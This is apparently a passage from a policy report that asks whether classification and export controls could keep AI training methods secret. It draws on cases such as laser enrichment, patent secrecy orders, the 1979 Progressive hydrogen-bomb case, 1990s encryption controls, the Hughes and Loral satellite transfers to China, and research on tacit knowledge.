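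SILEX was unusual but not the only case. Secrecy News once called it unique, then corrected itself after current and former Energy Department officials recalled a second laser enrichment process and some fusion work at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. In 1972 the government also told "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process worked, so that officials could say what was secret.

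Classification did not stop Silex from licensing its uranium process in 2006 to Global Laser Enrichment, then a venture led by General Electric and Hitachi. The venture won a federal licence for a plant in North Carolina in 2012, despite opposition from arms control groups, which feared that laser enrichment would help weapons spread. It never built the plant. It blamed poor market conditions, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2*, and Silex's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) also describes a depressed fuel market and a partner trying to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that the venture gave up the licence in January 2021 as its ownership passed to Silex, with 51 per cent, and the Canadian company Cameco.

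The new owners continued the work. Silex's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions a classified manufacturing operation in North Carolina and a full-scale laser system that staff in Sydney designed and built for it. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) reported that the regulator licensed a $1.76 billion plant in Paducah, Kentucky, on 30 November 2026, and that Cameco will buy its entire output. Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reported that the owners have not yet made a final investment decision and hope to start production by the end of 2030.

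The process has therefore gone 25 years under classification without a commercial plant. Secrecy may have raised the cost and narrowed the choice of partners, but the companies blame the fuel market, and no public evidence separates the two effects. It is just as hard to tell whether secrecy kept the process from other countries. Silex knows of no other laser enrichment technology as close to commercial use, but that would be expected either if secrecy had worked or if the process were difficult and unprofitable. The two governments chose which foreigners could have the know-how, but classification never kept it inside the United States. Australians invented the process, and Australians and Canadians now own the company that uses it.

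An AI company would have less reason than Silex to accept secrecy. Silex wanted to sell to a few regulated nuclear businesses, and its customers didn't need to know how the lasers worked. An AI developer hires widely, changes its methods every few months and may want to publish some of them to attract researchers.

### Sealed patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a wartime power to keep inventions secret. Staff at the Patent Office screen applications and pass sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the inventor receives no patent while the order lasts and may not disclose the invention without permission. Wilful disclosure can bring two years in prison and a $10,000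 fine. An order runs for a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

Inventors under secrecy orders can claim compensation, but they must prove an actual loss, which is difficult when they could not show the invention to a customer. In 1980, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that an inventor could base a claim on lost financing and licensing deals. After a trial, he recovered nothing because his evidence of those losses was speculative.

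*Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video (Hansen, 2026), put the number of secrecy orders in force at 6,543 in February 2026. The most recent official figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 at the end of September 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 45 in 2020. Few orders concern inventors with no connection to the government. The Patent Office calls these "John Doe" orders and reported none in 2024, while Hansen puts the number at 18 in 2025. Agencies do not publish the criteria they use (FAS, 2018), so outsiders can't tell how many orders cover software. Economists could study the orders of the Second World War because the government later lifted them.

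For AI training methods, the Act's main weakness is that it depends on a patent application. Companies apply for patents when they are willing to reveal an invention in return for a temporary monopoly, so a company that wants to keep a data mix or a reinforcement learning recipe secret doesn't apply. The Act can therefore stop an inventor from making a method public, but officials may never learn of a method that a company passes privately to a partner abroad.

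### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has tried only once to enforce born secrecy against a publisher in court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, wanted to show how much a curious citizen could learn about the hydrogen bomb. He read technical literature and encyclopedias, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who worked on the programme. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article in 1979. A draft reached the Energy Department, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

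An order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lawyers have treated the phrase as the test ever since.

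The magazine argued that Morland had worked from public sources, so the article could not reveal a secret. Government lawyers replied that parts of the article were not public, and that a person could create Restricted Data by assembling public facts into a working explanation. On that view, it did not matter that Morland had no clearance or that his sources were public.

Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against publishing the article in March 1979. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, although he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one also takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. He also thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. His concern was therefore that publication would speed up another country's progress, which is also the usual concern with export controls. Because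 the weapon was so destructive, even a small saving in time seemed intolerable to him. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised such an injunction. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, a researcher working for its side found reports on bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had responded to the lawsuit by running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a long letter from him that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeal court ruled on whether born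 secrecy is constitutional, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds no other case that has directly addressed the question.

The court could bind the magazine but not others who could work out the same thing. The lawsuit also revealed to readers which parts of the article the government considered important.

### Twenty-five years of trying to contain cryptography

After the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most American experts on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Mathematicians at British intelligence had found the same idea several years earlier and kept it classified. Their work stayed secret until 1997, but that did not stop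 Diffie and Hellman from discovering the idea independently.

American officials tried to restrain public research on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a society of engineers that publishing papers on the subject might break arms export rules. The following year the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The inventors went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months. The NSA then settled for a voluntary arrangement, under which researchers could send it papers before publication from the early 1980s. It could request changes but not require them, and it requested few.

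Officials had more success controlling products. Until 1996 they treated most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. They readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and by the mid-1990s a determined student with access to a university's computers could try them all. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. Companies such as Netscape shipped a browser with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker version to everyone else.

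Individuals were harder to control than companies. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the software.

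Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A federal court ruled that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the rules changed before it could. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it.

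By then the government was relaxing its controls. It moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export strong encryption products to most customers after a review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials. The court cases contributed, but commercial pressure probably mattered more. American companies were losing business to foreign sellers of strong encryption, and online shopping needed security that worked across borders.

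The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary foreign products, perhaps for most of the 1990s, which may have helped the NSA considerably. They did little to delay the spread of the knowledge behind it, because anyone who could read the journals could write the software. The controls also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites and browsers use the weak 1990s keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

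### The argument for classifying AI research

Mark, at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher examine a scheme in which federal agencies could classify AI research even when a private company had done it. They take the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go further and have a treaty restrict research into AI algorithms. The case for American classification rests on four premises:

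1. Some AI research would be dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Officials can tell that research apart from the rest.
3. So few people hold it that a secret can last.
4. The courts will let the government restrain those people.

The danger of nuclear weapons was clear to everyone by 1946, but Mark and Scher concede that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI as of 2025. The government's later allegations about Anthropic's Fable 5 concerned a finished model. A training recipe is further from causing harm, because someone must first find the chips and data to use it. The history of encryption also suggests that danger alone is not enough to justify restrictions. Strong encryption helped foreign governments and criminals hide their messages, but it also protected banks and hospitals, and the government eventually decided that restricting it did too much harm. AI training methods are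 closer to encryption than to bomb design in this respect, since most of their uses are civilian.

It is hard to define which ideas about AI training a secrecy rule should cover. The Atomic Energy Act defines its subject by reference to a weapon and a few materials. Even so, officials in 1972 had to ask everyone working on isotope separation to come forward, because they couldn't otherwise know which experiments had succeeded. Encryption rules used key length, which was easy to measure but stopped being meaningful as computers improved. Ideas about training have no similar measure. Computing power can be used to identify a large model, but developers can test a reinforcement learning procedure on a small one. Officials could classify a whole area of research, which would restrict a lot of harmless work, or individual discoveries, which companies would first have to tell them about.

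The best evidence that secrecy can work among a few experts comes from before the Manhattan Project. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany, including a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification which suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its physicists had known the American result. Secrecy worked because very few people knew the result and the Germans made a mistake. It did not have to conceal the underlying physics, which scientists had been publishing for decades.

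If Scher is right that the relevant researchers number in the tens of thousands, AI has no comparably small group. Only a few dozen of them may know a particular recipe, so a company could perhaps keep it secret for a while. But British intelligence also confined public-key cryptography to a few people, and outsiders still discovered it independently within several years. With nuclear weapons, a country that learned how a bomb worked still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which took years and large factories to produce. AI would lack a similar barrier unless governments also controlled chips tightly.

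Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could classify private AI research. They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. If they are right, the law helps a government least when it wants to protect methods. An order against publishing a paper on training would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It would probably struggle to show that the harm was immediate, because a reader would still need months of work and a large cluster. Judge Warren discounted a similar delay because the eventual harm was a hydrogen bomb, but his ruling binds no other court.

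Leaks are also awkward to prosecute, because prosecutors may have to reveal more of a secret to prove that someone leaked it. Agencies therefore often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly. The threat of discipline can deter a contractor who wants to keep a security clearance, but it gives officials little leverage over an engineer at a private company who never had one.

The government would have a stronger legal case if it left publication alone and restricted only private help given to particular foreigners. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as how to use international law, and did not require proof of an imminent attack. In 2008 a federal court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, although he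 argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher use *Holder* to defend limits on releasing dangerous models, but the case is closer to that of a consultant coaching a foreign laboratory, because the banned activity was teaching. A court might still distinguish a Chinese AI company from a terrorist group, and the comparison would be weaker the more ordinary the company's business.

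## Cases in which companies passed controlled know-how abroad

The American government has long restricted the help private companies may give foreign rocket builders. In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets kept failing. Both companies had government licences to launch satellites from China. In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee, usually called the Cox Committee, to investigate. Its report describes, almost day by day, how the know-how left the companies even though both had lawyers and export managers.

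### A licence for the satellite

Satellite owners could save a great deal of money by launching from China. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique of the committee's work published by Stanford University, put American launch prices at two to four times Chinese and Russian ones. But China's rocket builders also made missiles, so advice that made their rockets more reliable might also improve their missiles.

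American officials therefore licensed the satellite and the information needed to launch it. Hughes could tell the launch crew how heavy its satellite was and how to attach it. But a 1991 licence condition, quoted in the committee's chapter on Hughes, barred the company from providing "any hardware or technical assistance whatsoever" that might help China improve its rockets. Under the State Department's arms export rules, advice on repairing a rocket was a defence service and needed separate approval, even though the rocket was Chinese.

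The committee's chapter on Loral, also on GovInfo, uses the example of an encyclopaedia article to show that export controls can apply even when the information is public. Anyone may give the article to a foreigner, but an experienced engineer who uses it to guide a technical discussion may need approval, because the foreigner also receives her judgement about what matters.

### Hughes and the nose cone

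In December 1992 a Long March 2E rocket carrying a Hughes satellite, Optus B2, exploded about 48 seconds after lift-off. Hughes engineers came to believe that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during the climb, had collapsed and crushed the satellite. The rocket's chief designer refused to accept this. Hughes was waiting to launch another satellite on the same type of rocket and wanted the fairing strengthened first.

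In October 1993 Peter Herron, who managed Hughes's next launch, wrote to a colleague that Washington was unlikely to let the company recommend improvements. He suggested asking the Chinese engineers how they would carry out some "Hughes requested" changes, including stronger rivets and a bracket to stop the two halves of the fairing from overlapping. The Chinese side increased the number of screws holding the nose cap from 21 to 41 but did not stiffen the structure. A Hughes engineer called the changes "token". The next launch succeeded in August 1994. In January 1995 another Long March 2E exploded with the Apstar 2 satellite on board, and Hughes concluded that the fairing had failed again in strong winter winds.

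The Chinese side mostly declined the remedy Hughes had offered. The committee understood that Chinese officials rejected the structural fix because accepting it would have meant admitting fault for the first crash. Hughes's chief technologist thought his full set of changes would have saved Apstar 2.

The second investigation involved much closer teaching. Hughes staff worked beside Chinese engineers in Beijing on coupled loads analysis, which calculates how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. In July 1995, an engineer at a Hughes factory told a visiting CIA analyst about a free exchange in which people had "rolled up their sleeves". The Defense Department later inferred that Hughes had passed on enough know-how to correct the main faults in the Chinese method. A Chinese rebuttal of July 1999, reproduced in FAS (1999), argued that commercial launch companies commonly share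 such calculations and that nobody can reconstruct a satellite from them. That may be true, but the Defense Department was worried about what China had learned about its own rocket.

Hughes had a form of government permission. By 1995 the Commerce Department licensed some satellites, while the State Department still licensed anything that could improve a rocket. Hughes and Commerce staff agreed on that division in March. In April, Hughes took charts of the fairing's weaknesses to one of those staff, Gene Christiansen, who let the company share them. In August he cleared the company's full failure report. He consulted nobody at State or Defense, and said he had assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite. He later called the approval a mistake. All five federal agencies the committee asked, including Commerce, said that a fairing is part of the rocket.

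### Loral and the guidance unit

On 15 February 1996 a new Long March 3B carrying Loral's Intelsat 708 satellite tipped over at launch and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. The Chinese launch company soon blamed a broken wire in the inertial measurement unit, which tracks a rocket's orientation. Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures and would not cover the next launch until outside experts reviewed this finding. At the launch company's request, Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, chaired the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz, and retired experts from other firms.

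The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California in April, then in Beijing. The guidance unit contained several pivoting frames, and the Chinese team thought that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and reconnected during the flight. The team's simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. The team also dismissed a strangely flat reading from the follow-up frame as bad data, but the reviewers thought it might be genuine. They pointed out that one break without reconnection would explain the crash more simply, and that the break could be elsewhere. They told the Chinese engineers to account for the whole flight and test the alternatives. They also advised them on wiring, cleanliness and quality control.

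Loral's staff faxed a draft report to China on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. Around 20 May the Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame, which they had earlier ruled out as the cause. They finished the tests a month later and eventually traced the crash to failing wire connections in that frame's amplifier.

Loral had export controls, but they failed at several points. At a security meeting on 11 April, an outside member advised sending any report to the State Department first. Those present agreed, but nobody took responsibility for telling Lim. Loral's technology control manager then told the reviewers, wrongly, that they could discuss anything already public. The company's general counsel found the draft on her desk on 9 May and sent it to outside lawyers, unaware that it had reached China two days earlier. On 10 May an export manager told the review's secretary to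 hold the report. By the manager's account, the secretary said he understood. The secretary faxed the final version to China that day, after Lim had signed the covering letter.

Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Defense Department, learned of the report around 14 May from an article in the trade newspaper *Space News*. He telephoned Loral to ask which licence covered the work, but there was none. The government discovered the transfer within a week of the first fax, but it could not get the advice back.

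### What China gained

Government agencies disagreed about the damage. The CIA looked only at China's ballistic missiles and found in June 1996 that the report had disclosed no significant missile know-how. Two months later the Defense Department saw potential for moderate harm and concluded that the review had very likely led China to the true fault. A joint team from several agencies reported in 1998 that China may have found the fault "more quickly" because of the review. Its greatest technical concern was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure and could apply the same approach to missiles. The team thought China was unlikely to use this guidance unit in future intercontinental missiles.

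The Cox Committee went further, concluding that Hughes and Loral had transferred missile design information without the required licences, and that the information had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It also thought China could adapt the guidance unit for a missile launched from a lorry.

Lewis Franklin, a retired aerospace executive and intelligence specialist, disputed most of this in the Stanford critique. He argued that road travel and rapid acceleration would strain a mobile missile's guidance unit far more than a satellite launch would, and that China's missiles would probably not need such an elaborate fairing. He thought some Chinese engineers had probably already doubted the official explanation of the 1996 crash. He also thought it was unclear whether the companies needed separate licences for the reviews.

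Franklin's legal argument is weak in Loral's case. The committee found that the licence for Intelsat 708 barred technical assistance with Chinese rockets. Loral's licences for two other satellites, received in January and February 1996, expressly excluded failure analysis. Franklin is more persuasive about the effect. The committee could show what the reviewers suggested and what the Chinese engineers did next, but not when those engineers would have found the fault alone. One reviewer thought they would have stuck with the wrong answer. If so, a perfect control might have delayed the correct diagnosis until another rocket crashed, and perhaps longer.

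By about 2003, China had reported 28 consecutive successful launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair. The advice probably contributed, but a launch company that had lost three customers' satellites had strong reason to improve without it. American firms also benefited, according to Franklin, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was*. He noted that Chinese rockets mostly launched American-built satellites and had helped American companies dominate the Asian market.

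### The settlements

In January 2002, Loral signed a consent agreement with the U.S. Department of State without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay $14 million over seven years and spend $6 million on compliance, $2 million of which it had already spent. USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) reported that this was the largest fine an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. Loral's satellite-building subsidiary had annual sales of about $1.4 billion. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation, according to a company statement in SpaceNews' *Justice Department Declines Further Action*.

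Hughes took longer to settle. It had sold its satellite business to Boeing in 2000, and the two companies disputed the allegations until the State Department brought 123 charges in December 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. They settled in March 2003 for $32 million. Boeing (2003) explained that only $20 million of this was cash, payable over seven years, and that the rest was past and future spending on compliance. WTTL, a trade newsletter, compared the penalty with the companies' 2002 sales of $54 billion for Boeing and $8.9 billion for Hughes.

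Losing access to China may have hurt Loral more than the fine did. In December 1998 the State Department barred Loral's satellite subsidiary from exporting anything on the US Munitions List to China, partly because officials doubted its reliability. The ban was still in force when Loral settled.

### Five other ways know-how got out

Standard Oil of New Jersey shared know-how with the German chemical company IG Farben at a time when American law generally allowed it. In 1929 the two companies agreed to stay out of each other's main business, and Standard gave IG about 2 per cent of its own shares in exchange for the rights outside Germany to a process for making oil from coal. In the mid-1930s the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which Standard owned jointly with General Motors, helped set up German production of tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that military aircraft needed. An executive at the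 American chemical company du Pont had warned Ethyl about the additive's military value. After the war, a Senate committee published a document in which IG credited the Americans with supplying production plans and practical experience. IG may have exaggerated, because it had an interest in showing its own government that the partnership had been worthwhile.

The German government was stricter than the American one. It did not let IG give Standard the manufacturing know-how for buna, a synthetic rubber, even though Standard had shared its own research on another type. When Japan cut off most supplies of natural rubber in 1942, American companies had to work out large-scale production with government money, and within about two years they were making synthetic rubber in huge quantities. Germany's refusal delayed them and raised their costs but did not stop them. In March 1942, Standard, several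 affiliates and some executives paid a total of $50,000 in fines to settle American antitrust charges. The charges concerned restraints on competition, and sharing know-how with Germany had not in itself been illegal.

Toshiba Machine in Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, deceived the officials who issued their export licences. In the early 1980s they supplied a Leningrad shipyard with four large machines for shaping ship propellers, and the electronic controllers and software to run them. Smoother propellers make submarines harder to hear. Western governments had agreed not to sell such advanced machines to the Soviet Union, so the companies described them on export papers as a simpler type, and officials checked only the papers. In late 1985 an employee of a Japanese trading company that had worked on the deal reported the sale to CoCom, the body that coordinated the Western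 allies' export controls. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation, and Japanese police did not act until 1987.

The Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $16,000, though the company had earned about $17 million from the four machines. Two executives received suspended sentences. By then it was too late to prosecute the original shipments. In 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. How much the machines helped Soviet submarines is disputed, because Soviet designers had been making submarines quieter for years and Norwegian police found that other Western firms had sold similar equipment.

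ITT, the main supplier of night-vision goggles to the American armed forces, sent controlled drawings and specifications to companies in China, Singapore and Britain. It wanted cheaper parts, and suppliers needed the specifications to make them. Some of the material concerned a classified filter that protects goggles against lasers. The arms export rules clearly applied, but managers treated licences as an obstacle to production. In March 2007, ITT pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and omitting material facts from reports to the State Department. Investigators had been examining the company since 2001 and traced violations back to the 1980s. ITT agreed to pay $100 million, including $28 million in proceeds from its crimes. It could spend half of the total on developing better night-vision equipment for the government.

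Pratt & Whitney Canada used the prospect of a civilian helicopter to justify work on a military one. The company supplied engines for China's Z-10, and its American sister company Hamilton Sundstrand adapted the engine control software. In its 2012 guilty plea, Pratt & Whitney Canada admitted knowing from the start, in 2000, that the Z-10 was an attack helicopter. When its Chinese customer said that a civilian version would follow, its marketing staff wondered whether that programme was "real or imagined", but they also hoped for a civilian market worth up to $2 billion. Engine software for civilian helicopters faced much lighter controls. Modifying it for an attack helicopter brought it under the arms export rules, and the United States had banned arms sales to China since 1989.

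Hamilton Sundstrand stopped work in early 2004 after learning of a possible export problem. Pratt & Whitney Canada then modified the software itself and kept sending it until June 2005. The companies told the State Department in July 2006, a few months after an investor group had asked their parent, United Technologies, about the helicopter. Their disclosure contained false statements. In 2012, the three companies agreed to pay more than $75 million.

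CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, hired former Samsung staff to help it make advanced memory chips. Seoul prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 and alleged that one departing researcher had copied Samsung's process by hand, step by step. Korean newspapers reported about 600 steps, a figure that comes from the prosecution's account. The method is plausible, since handwriting leaves no trace in a company's computer logs. South Korean law protects the process as a national core technology, which nobody may take abroad without going through the government.

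A list of steps would have saved CXMT a lot of experimenting, but it still had to make the process work on its own equipment. Prosecutors said that former Samsung staff helped with this and that CXMT produced its first chips of this class in 2023, about seven years after the first leak. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, more than $1 billion, over five years developing the process. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison at first instance. Korean courts can punish departing employees much more easily than the foreign company that hires them.

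| Case | What passed | Rule | Why it failed | Time to detection | Penalty and commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, 1993–95 | Fairing advice; help with load calculations | US arms export rules and licence conditions | Company relied on approval from the wrong agency | Monitor raised concerns within months; Defense received the reports in 1998 | Shared $32m settlement, $20m in cash; the Apstar 2 sale was worth $93m |
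| Loral, 1996 | Diagnosis of a guidance fault | US arms export rules and licence conditions | Staff did not pass on or follow warnings | About a week | $20m, including $6m for compliance; Loral kept its next Chinese launch, but no fee for the advice is known |
| Standard Oil and IG Farben, 1929–39 | Fuel additive and rubber know-how | No general US export control | Sharing was lawful | Officials publicised the partnership in 1942 | $50,000 in antitrust fines; rights to German processes |
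| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, 1981–84 | Propeller machines, controllers and software | Japanese and Norwegian law under CoCom | False export papers | About three years to the tip-off | About $16,000 fine in Japan, plus US trade bans; about $17m in sales |
| ITT, 1980s–2006 | Night-vision drawings and specifications | US arms export rules | Managers put cheap supply before licences | Up to two decades | $100m; $28m in criminal proceeds |
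| Pratt & Whitney Canada, 2000–05 | Engine control software | US arms export rules and arms embargo | Civilian programme hid military use | About four years from the first software exports | Over $75m, shared with two affiliates; hoped-for market of up to $2bn |
| Samsung and CXMT, from 2016 | Memory-chip process steps and experience | South Korean industrial technology law | Staff carried know-how to a new employer | About seven years | Prison for individuals; CXMT saved much of the cost of development |

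### Who noticed, and when controls held

The table includes only cases that were discovered, so it shows how controls fail but not how often. The discoveries depended heavily on luck. Kovac read a newspaper, a trading company employee wrote a letter, and an investor group asked an awkward question. In Hughes's case, the licensing official saw the controlled information in advance and approved it.

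Better training might have helped Loral, where several people understood the rule but failed to act in time. It would have done little to stop Toshiba Machine or Pratt & Whitney Canada, whose staff knew what they were selling. Larger penalties might deter such companies, but the table can't show how large they would need to be, because it gives sales rather than profit. A company also weighs its chance of getting caught, which outsiders can't measure.

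The cases differ in how much the recipient could do with what it received. Toshiba Machine's customer received equipment it could use once technicians had installed it. Loral's reviewers gave China a short list of possible faults and showed its engineers how to test for them. This taught a form of tacit knowledge, similar to the skill AI engineers use to work out why a training run has gone wrong. American arms export rules cover such teaching directly, unlike the dual-use rules that apply to most AI work.

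Controls did stop some deals. In February 1999 the US government refused to let Hughes sell a $450 million satellite system to a consortium with Chinese owners, partly because it feared military use. Loral built the Chinasat-8 satellite for a Chinese customer but could not get permission to deliver it, and another operator eventually bought it. A company can also stop work on a transfer once its staff realise what it is for, as Hamilton Sundstrand did in 2004, although its sister company carried on without it.

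The settlements also brought closer supervision. Loral had to appoint an outside compliance official, with full access to its staff and records, to oversee its dealings with China. It also had to let the State Department audit its sites. Such measures make it harder for staff to send a report abroad before a lawyer has finished reviewing it. No public evidence shows how many later transfers they prevented.

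Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department in March 1999. Later that year, Johnston and colleagues found that the department could not process applications predictably and that some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites. Universities working on research satellites had to register as munitions contractors. The stricter rules largely ended launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, which also removed most occasions for joint failure reviews. Chinese operators bought satellites from a European manufacturer that avoided controlled American parts, and China launched some of them on Long March rockets.

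## What academic studies find about secrecy, espionage and skill

Loral's reviewers helped Chinese engineers partly by meeting them and arguing over the evidence, and nobody can say how much the faxed report alone would have helped. Sociologists and historians have studied similar transfers in university laser laboratories and in nuclear and biological weapons programmes. They mostly interviewed people who had to make a borrowed design work, and found that documents alone seldom enabled them to do so quickly. Economists have used patents and a spy agency's records to estimate how secrecy and theft affected whole industries.

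### A laser nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Its staff had first operated one in 1968, but the design stayed classified for two years. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the know-how reached Britain. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed scientists there, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in the transfer.

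The equipment for the laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had one, or from staff who moved between laboratories. Collins counted twelve main links through which the know-how travelled, and four of them involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period.

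Much of what the unsuccessful builders were missing sounds trivial. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of where to put a large capacitor, which stores electric charge. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode. Others had only a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how far apart to place the parts. They sensibly put the capacitor on the bench, but this made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work.

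Even the laboratories that taught others did not always know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which the receiving laboratory could not manage. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thought that cooperation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but university laboratories saw one another as competitors. They seldom turned visitors away, but some scientists answered only the questions a visitor asked, knowing that he would not think to ask the important ones.

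A company could use the same tactic to limit what a foreign customer learns. It could also pass on the crucial advice in a short conversation that no licensing officer would hear about.

Collins studied only seven laboratories and one device, and he accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without help. He added in a footnote that a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Classifying the design for two years may therefore have given the Canadians little lead over the most capable foreign laboratories, while weaker ones still needed personal help after the design was public.

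### Blueprints without experience

*Knowing Machines* includes a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of how people learn to design nuclear weapons. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. They said a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

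The Soviet Union tried to copy an American atomic bomb from documents. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Those four years are a poor measure of missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country the war had wrecked. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to justify asking for 70 people, then found that he needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Fuchs's information did let them pursue fewer alternatives at once.

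Cleared staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both failed. One left the tower that had held the device standing. The laboratory had chosen an unfamiliar fuel instead of copying an existing bomb, so the failures partly reflect a riskier design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis adds the case of Pakistan, which reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982. Relying on press reports, he thinks this help hardly sped up the Pakistani programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device.

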